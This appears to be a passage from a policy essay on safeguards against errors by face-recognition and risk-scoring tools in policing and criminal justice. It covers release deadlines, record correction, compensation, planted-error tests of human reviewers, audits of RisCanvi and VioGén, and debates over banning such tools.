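An agency or legislature could fix much of this with two deadlines. The first would cover identity:

1. Within 24 hours of the arrest, the force that sought it sends the jail and the defence lawyer the notice, the picture and the candidate list.
2. An officer from outside the investigation compares the picture and the suspect's description with the person in the cell. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, so even a tape measure can help.
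3. Within 48 hours, a judge from the state that issued the warrant hears the person by video and decides whether the warrant names the right one.

The third step avoids the limits on extradition hearings. Although judges in Oklahoma can't reconsider a Maryland warrant, a Maryland judge can withdraw it, which removes the grounds for extradition.

The second deadline would end the detention automatically after, for example, seven days, unless the prosecutor presents new corroborating evidence. If a release date or visa is in dispute, that evidence would be the original document.

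Ordinary reviews protect an innocent person less than automatic release does. If each review has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong match, she would spend an average of 14 days in jail with weekly reviews and 60 days with monthly ones. But those figures assume that each review is an independent chance to catch the error, and a second judge who reads the same file is likely to make the same mistake. If nothing in the file reveals the error, reviewing it again will not free her. With automatic release, she goes home on the seventh day unless other evidence happens to point to her.

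Automatic release would also free some guilty people while a laboratory was still testing their DNA. A prosecutor who had solid corroboration at the time of the arrest could use it for the first renewal, so the rule would mainly affect cases that rest on a match and a line-up. The judge could allow one extension for a specific test with a due date for the results. The prosecution could continue after release, because a court can order supervision while the police keep investigating.

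### Correcting the records

Releasing the person doesn't remove the error from files that others hold. One bad match to Williams led to three criminal cases. After the first Maryland county had the name, the bank investigator told police in two more counties that the thief was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the earlier investigation.

The police force that made the error should keep a list of everyone who received the person's name, send each recipient a correction, and follow up until they confirm it. The list would include the warrant database, other police forces, immigration agencies and any company that supplied or received the picture. Courts need the correction too, because tools like COMPAS count earlier arrests, and a wrongful arrest could raise the person's risk score years later.

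Police should delete the booking photograph of anyone arrested because of a false match from the gallery they search. If the photograph stays in a gallery that is searched 10,000 times a year, and the software wrongly matches two people once in a million comparisons, the person has about a 1% chance each year of another false match. The police should keep a sealed record of the original search, because the person may need it in court and the force needs it to count its mistakes.

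### Compensation

Suing the officers takes years and often fails. American compensation laws mostly cover wrongly convicted people, which leaves out Williams and Lipps, whose charges never reached a verdict. The European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to compensation for unlawful detention, but an arrest on reasonable suspicion can be lawful even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

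A fixed daily payment would be simpler. Germany pays people for time in custody when the case ends without a conviction, generally without requiring proof that an official was at fault. It raised the rate to €75 a day in 2020, which comes to less than €14,000 for six months in jail. That is little for someone who lost her job, as Williams did, so a payment scheme should also cover proven financial losses.

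If the force that asked for the warrant has to compensate the detained person, its managers have a reason to look into a claim of mistaken identity on the first day. But prosecutors may hold on to a weak case, or press for a guilty plea, to avoid the payment. A state fund could pay the person and recover only part of the cost from the force, which would weaken both incentives.

The payment should also cover the journey home. When prosecutors dropped the last charges against Williams, the jail released her in mid-December with no phone or money, halfway across the country from her family.

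## Measuring whether the safeguards work

Compensation claims cover only errors that somebody has discovered. To learn how many wrong outputs its reviewers miss, an agency has to test the reviewers and the software together.

### Why override rates mislead

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, is the easiest figure to collect. Suppose software produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer overrides 30 outputs, 20 rightly and ten wrongly. Two thirds of her overrides are right, but she has caught only 20% of the errors. After her review, 90 decisions are wrong, the 80 she missed and the ten she introduced.

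Other reviewers could have the same 3% override rate and very different results:

| Reviewer | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors caught | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides wrongly | 30 | 0 | 30% | 70 |
| The reviewer above | 20 | 10 | 20% | 90 |
| Picks cases at random | 3 | 27 | 3% | 124 |

The override rate limits the share of errors a reviewer can catch. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who changes 3% of all outputs can catch at most 30% of the errors. But if only 1% are wrong, the same reviewer could catch every error. The override rate therefore means little until the agency knows how often the software is wrong.

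Green points out that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is in effect automated. A manager might respond by requiring staff to override 10% of outputs. If the reviewer in the example met that target by changing another 70 cases at random, she would correct about six more errors and introduce about 64 new ones, raising the number of wrong decisions from 90 to 148.

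### RisCanvi

Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi when they decide on leave, transfers and parole. According to Agudo and colleagues, officials disagree with its ratings 3.2% of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, written when the tool was eleven years old, quotes a justice department official who put agreement at 95% of cases, "if not more". The two figures are consistent, but neither measures how often the ratings were wrong.

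Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an external audit of RisCanvi, provides better evidence on that. For violent reoffending, the auditors used data that tracked people released from prison in 2015 until 2020. About 6.8% of them returned to prison for a violent offence. RisCanvi's full 43-question form had rated 28% of those who returned for a violent offence as high risk, and 10% of everyone else.

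At those rates, 68 of every 1,000 people would reoffend violently. Of those 68, 19 would be rated high risk and 49 would not. Another 93 people would be rated high risk but not reoffend violently. In total, 142 ratings would not match what people later did. Officials who changed 3.2% of the 1,000 ratings could have corrected at most 32 of these, or 23%.

This is only a rough ceiling, because the 3.2% covers other risks too and the auditors counted a medium rating as a miss. A contradicted rating also isn't necessarily a mistake, because some people with a true risk of 15% will reoffend and no official could have known which ones.

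The audit doesn't show whether the officials improve the ratings, because its error figures cover only the algorithm, not the protocol that staff follow afterwards. It did find problems that override rates would not reveal. Some of the weights dated from 2010, and one cut-off was 0.97 in the running software but 3.20 in the documentation. The auditors recommended a report on accuracy and bias at least every six months.

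Catalonia's justice department told Ara, a Catalan newspaper, that the audit had found "a robust predictive capacity". Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, did its own reverse-engineering study and concluded that RisCanvi "does not meet the required standards of reliability and fairness", according to Civic Tech Field Guide's entry on *Automating (In)Justice*. The two conclusions may partly reflect different standards. Dribia compared RisCanvi with similar tools abroad, and its AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending is about as good as theirs. That comparison does not show whether RisCanvi predicts well enough to justify keeping someone in prison.

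### VioGén

Spanish police use VioGén to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. The rating mainly determines how much police protection a woman gets, but judges can also consider it when they decide on a restraining order or pre-trial detention for the man. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers keep the automatic rating in 95% of cases, and argues that the decision is therefore "being left to an algorithm". The audit's summary gives no source for the 95%.

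Officers can raise a VioGén rating but can't lower it, as Martínez Garay (2025) explains in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a report by a team from two Valencian universities. The team reanalysed a 2016 study of 407 cases. Within three months, there were new complaints in 17 of the 196 cases where VioGén had found some risk and in three of the 211 where it had found none.

Later events contradicted 182 of the 407 ratings, but the rules would have let officers correct only the three that were too low. Raising 5% of the ratings would have changed about 20, nearly seven times as many as were too low. So a 95% agreement rate doesn't prove that officers rubber-stamp the form, nor does it show whether they raise the ratings that need raising.

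Many of the other 179 ratings may have been right, because police protection may have prevented an attack. Martínez Garay cites a later study in which 13.6% of cases with police protection led to a new complaint, compared with 38.7% of 194 cases without it. But the researchers took those 194 from cases that police had reopened after a new complaint, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit.

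Spanish judges can ask forensic doctors to reassess a case. In 117 reassessments between March 2021 and March 2022, the doctors kept the police rating in 45% of cases, raised it in 34% and lowered it in 21%. They changed ratings far more often than police officers apparently do. But judges told the Valencian team they mostly request reassessments in doubtful or high-risk cases. The doctors also interview the man, whom police usually haven't questioned. The figures suggest how much new information can change a rating, but they don't show how often the police were wrong.

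All of these figures describe earlier versions of VioGén, since Spain in English (2025) has reported on an overhaul of the system.

### Planting known errors

To measure how many errors its reviewers catch, an agency can mix outputs it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work. Airports do this with baggage screeners. The software occasionally adds a picture of a gun to the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a message afterwards saying it was a test.

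For face matches, the agency could proceed like this:

1. A small team outside the review unit photographs volunteers, pairs each with a lookalike, and invents the rest of the file. No real suspect's name or picture appears in it.
2. A hidden code marks the file as a test. The reviewer sees an ordinary case, but the system blocks the file from reaching detectives, courts or any warrant database. The team checks this block before the first test.
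3. As soon as the reviewer has given her final answer, the screen tells her that the case was a test and shows her anything she missed.
4. The team records the result and removes the file.

Some of the planted matches should be correct, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The wrong ones should be about as hard to spot as real errors, and some of them should come with a clue outside the pictures, such as proof that the candidate was in prison on the day of the crime. The agency should tell staff that it runs such tests, but not when. It should also keep the tests rare, because people tend to miss what they seldom see, and frequent planted errors would make reviewers more alert than usual.

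To test reviews of risk scores, the team can plant a mistake in the calculation, since nobody knows the right prediction for a particular person. For example, it can enter 12 earlier arrests when the invented file lists two. Nobody should put a false document before a judge in a live case, but judges can review invented files in training. A school district can send its reviewers a test clip of a harmless object while the connection to the police is off, then check that everyone who saw the alert learns that it is over.

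A clean record says less than it seems to. If reviewers miss a share m of wrong outputs, and the tests are independent, the chance that they catch all of n planted errors is (1 − m)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If reviewers miss nothing in 60 tests, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tests without a miss. If reviewers miss six of 60, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

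These limits apply to the whole unit. If ten reviewers share the 60 tests, each gets six, and a reviewer who passes all six could still have a miss rate of up to 39%. A small agency may need several years to judge one reviewer fairly, or it could pool its tests with other agencies that use the same software and procedure. Reusing the same five pairs of faces to reach 60 tests would not help, because reviewers would soon recognise them.

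### Other measures

Planted errors show what reviewers do with test cases. An agency also needs figures from real ones:

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent per review | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the file | Whether a slow reviewer was paying attention |
| Reasons given | Whether reviewers cite facts about the case or paste in the same sentence | Whether the stated reason was the real one |
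| Share of arrests with recorded corroboration | Whether detectives follow the rule on paper | Whether the evidence was truly independent |
| Time from error to release | How quickly officials act on evidence of a mistake | Errors that nobody has noticed |
| Blind re-review of a random sample | Roughly how many errors got through | Errors that both reviewers would miss |

A police force could report corroboration in 100% of arrests if it counted every line-up as corroboration. An auditor therefore has to read a sample of the files and check whether the candidate's face had any effect on the evidence.

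The time from error to release should be measured from when evidence of the mistake first reaches any official, even one who lacks the power to act on it. In Porcha Woodruff's case, that was the day of her arrest, 19 days before the charges ended. The agency should publish the longest delay as well as the average, because an average of a few days could include one person held for six months.

Blind re-review comes closest to measuring the errors that remain. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the reviewer accepted 970, of which 80 were wrong. Suppose a colleague reviews a random 200 of these without seeing the first verdict or the software's answer. About 16 of the 200 should be wrong. If she catches 80% of errors, she will find about 13, which scales up to about 63 among the 970. Dividing 63 by her catch rate, which the agency knows from planted tests, gives about 79, close to the true 80.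 In practice she will also reject some correct matches, so somebody has to check each disagreement against new evidence before counting it as an error.

The people whom a decision affects can report problems that the agency's records don't contain. In the VioGén audit, more than 80% of the women Eticas interviewed described problems with the questionnaire, such as being in too much shock to understand what the police asked. An officer who carefully reviewed the rating would not have corrected the answers behind it. The percentage is imprecise because Eticas interviewed only 31 women, according to Martínez Garay.

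None of these measures shows whether people decide better with the tool than without it. The agency needs a randomised comparison like the Dane County trial to find that out.

### After a wrongful detention

When an agency discovers a wrongful detention, it should first save the original picture, the full list of candidates, the software version and the logs, because routine deletion may destroy them. Someone from outside the unit should then work out what each official knew, what they could have found out in the time they had, and whether they could have stopped the case.

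Hindsight makes this harder, because anyone who knows that the man was innocent will think the scar was obvious. To find out how obvious it was, the agency can mix the original file with similar ones and give them to ten reviewers who haven't heard of the case. If nine of the ten stop the arrest, the first reviewer probably made an unusual mistake. If only two do, replacing her would achieve little, and the agency should check whether the screen, the training or the information in the file led to the mistake.

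The investigator should also look for other people who may have been harmed by the same fault. If an officer misread a similarity score as the probability of guilt, his earlier cases need checking. If the software returned a bad match after an update, all matches since that update need checking. The detained person should be able to read and correct the draft report, since she may know that someone ignored her alibi when, according to the file, she never gave one.

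Near misses deserve the same treatment. If a jailer notices at the last moment that a release date is wrong, nobody suffers, but the calculation that produced it may still be wrong for other prisoners.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green doubts that better reviewing can make human oversight as effective as lawmakers expect. If people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors, and many of their overrides make decisions worse, a rule that requires human oversight gives false assurance. Officials adopt a tool they would otherwise have rejected as too inaccurate or unfair, because they expect someone to correct it. When the tool fails, the reviewer gets the blame instead of those who chose it.

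Green thinks the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS shows the problem with relying on a judge's discretion as a safeguard. The court allowed the scores in sentencing partly because the judge would have given Loomis the same sentence without them. Green argues that there is no reason to use scores if they may support only sentences that judges would have passed anyway. If they are supposed to improve sentencing, they have to change some sentences, and then the judge's discretion no longer protects defendants from errors in the scores.

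Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a tool before they use it. First, an agency must explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and provide evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the proposed oversight works. The agency then publishes this justification, which the public must review and approve before the tool can be used. A tool that violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted would fail no matter what oversight the agency proposed.

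People do correct some errors. Green cites research by De-Arteaga and colleagues on a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. The Dane County judge also imposed needless cash bail less often than the algorithm alone would have. Green's general claim is therefore too strong for some settings. But these results support his proposal, because an agency must test its own reviewers to find out whether they resemble the staff in Allegheny County.

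Another reply is that removing the algorithm leaves unaided human error in place. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city jailed some low-risk people and released some high-risk ones, and an agency that rejected every imperfect tool would keep those mistakes. Green does not want to abandon algorithms altogether, but his proposal puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to adopt a new tool. A useful tool could therefore wait years for approval while judges kept making avoidable errors. For detention, that delay seems acceptable if the agency uses the time to run a trial.

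The public review is the weaker half of the proposal. Prisoners and migrants have little political influence, and voters may approve a tool that burdens them. Louisiana's legislature openly passed the law that denies parole hearings to prisoners with moderate scores. Public review can expose a bad justification, but courts still have to protect people whom the majority would willingly detain.

The EDPS draws a narrower conclusion from similar evidence. It thinks that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency using it should presume that the system is making the decisions. If an agency's reviewers missed most planted errors, the agency would then have to ask whether the software was accurate enough to use without a reviewer.

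### Whether to ban predictive tools

Fair Trials, a criminal justice watchdog, wants to ban tools that predict crime or profile people in policing and criminal justice. It argues that the data these tools use reflect discriminatory policing, and that treating someone as a likely offender because of a profile undermines the presumption of innocence. *El Estado algorítmico*, a qualitative study of VioGén and RisCanvi, argues that the AI Act's human oversight requirement is ineffective in practice and calls for a "reserve of humanity" in public decisions.

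| Position | What happens to risk scores about people | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Trials | A ban | Also removes scores that help low-risk people get out |
| EU AI Act | A ban on crime predictions based solely on profiling or traits; duties for other high-risk uses | An agency may add one weak fact to escape the ban |
| Green | No use until the agency proves its case and the public approves | Approval may not protect unpopular groups |
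| Martínez Garay | Use with outside scrutiny, and more accuracy for decisions that restrict rights | Outsiders need data that agencies may withhold |

Evidence can't settle all of this disagreement. People who believe the state should never detain someone because of what similar people did will object even to an accurate score. Supporters of regulated use usually argue from results, such as fewer needless detentions, and experiments can test that argument.

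The objection in principle is strongest when a high score helps keep someone locked up. It is weaker when a score can only support release, because banning such scores could keep people in jail who would otherwise have gone home.

A ban also needs a definition that covers simple formulas. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) describes a table of ten factors that Spain's justice ministry commissioned in 1993. More than 200 court rulings cited the table in 2024. It rates foreign prisoners without ties as high risk even if they have no other risk factors. A ban that applied only to artificial intelligence might leave the table in use.

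### What would justify withdrawing a tool

An agency should decide before launch which results would end its use of a tool. Stop rules for the software cover faults that programmers can repair. The following findings would be reasons to withdraw the tool, at least for decisions about detention:

- **The use is unlawful.** No accuracy figure can rescue a rule that lets a score replace the facts the law requires.
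- **Reviewers can't catch its errors.** Suppose the agency requires them to catch 80% of planted errors, and they catch 36 of 60, or 60%. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. If a redesigned review fails too, the agency should withdraw the tool unless the software is accurate enough to act alone.
- **Decisions are no better with it.** The trial has to be large enough to detect a gain worth having.
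- **It harms one group more, and nobody can correct this.** Better average results would not excuse more needless detentions in that group.
- **The agency can't produce the evidence.** Spain's interior ministry sent Martínez Garay's team a first sample of VioGén cases with no data on new attacks. An agency that still can't supply such data by a fixed date should lose permission to use the tool for detention.

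Sometimes only one part of a tool needs to be dropped. RisCanvi's short screening form rates the risk that prisoners will break the terms of their sentence, for example while on leave. Dribia Data Research found that the form had given a high rating to none of the prisoners who went on to do so, and to 3.6% of those who did not. Such breaches are rare, and a high rating for any other risk sends a prisoner on to the full assessment, so the wider protocol may have caught some of the prisoners this rating missed. But unless the prison service can show that it did, it should stop using this part of the form.

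An agency can also withdraw a tool from one decision and keep it for another. Martínez Garay points out that a rating accurate enough to give a woman police protection may not be accurate enough to restrict the accused man's rights. If VioGén wrongly rates a woman as being in danger, police may patrol past her home unnecessarily, but a judge who relies on the same rating may jail a man until his trial.
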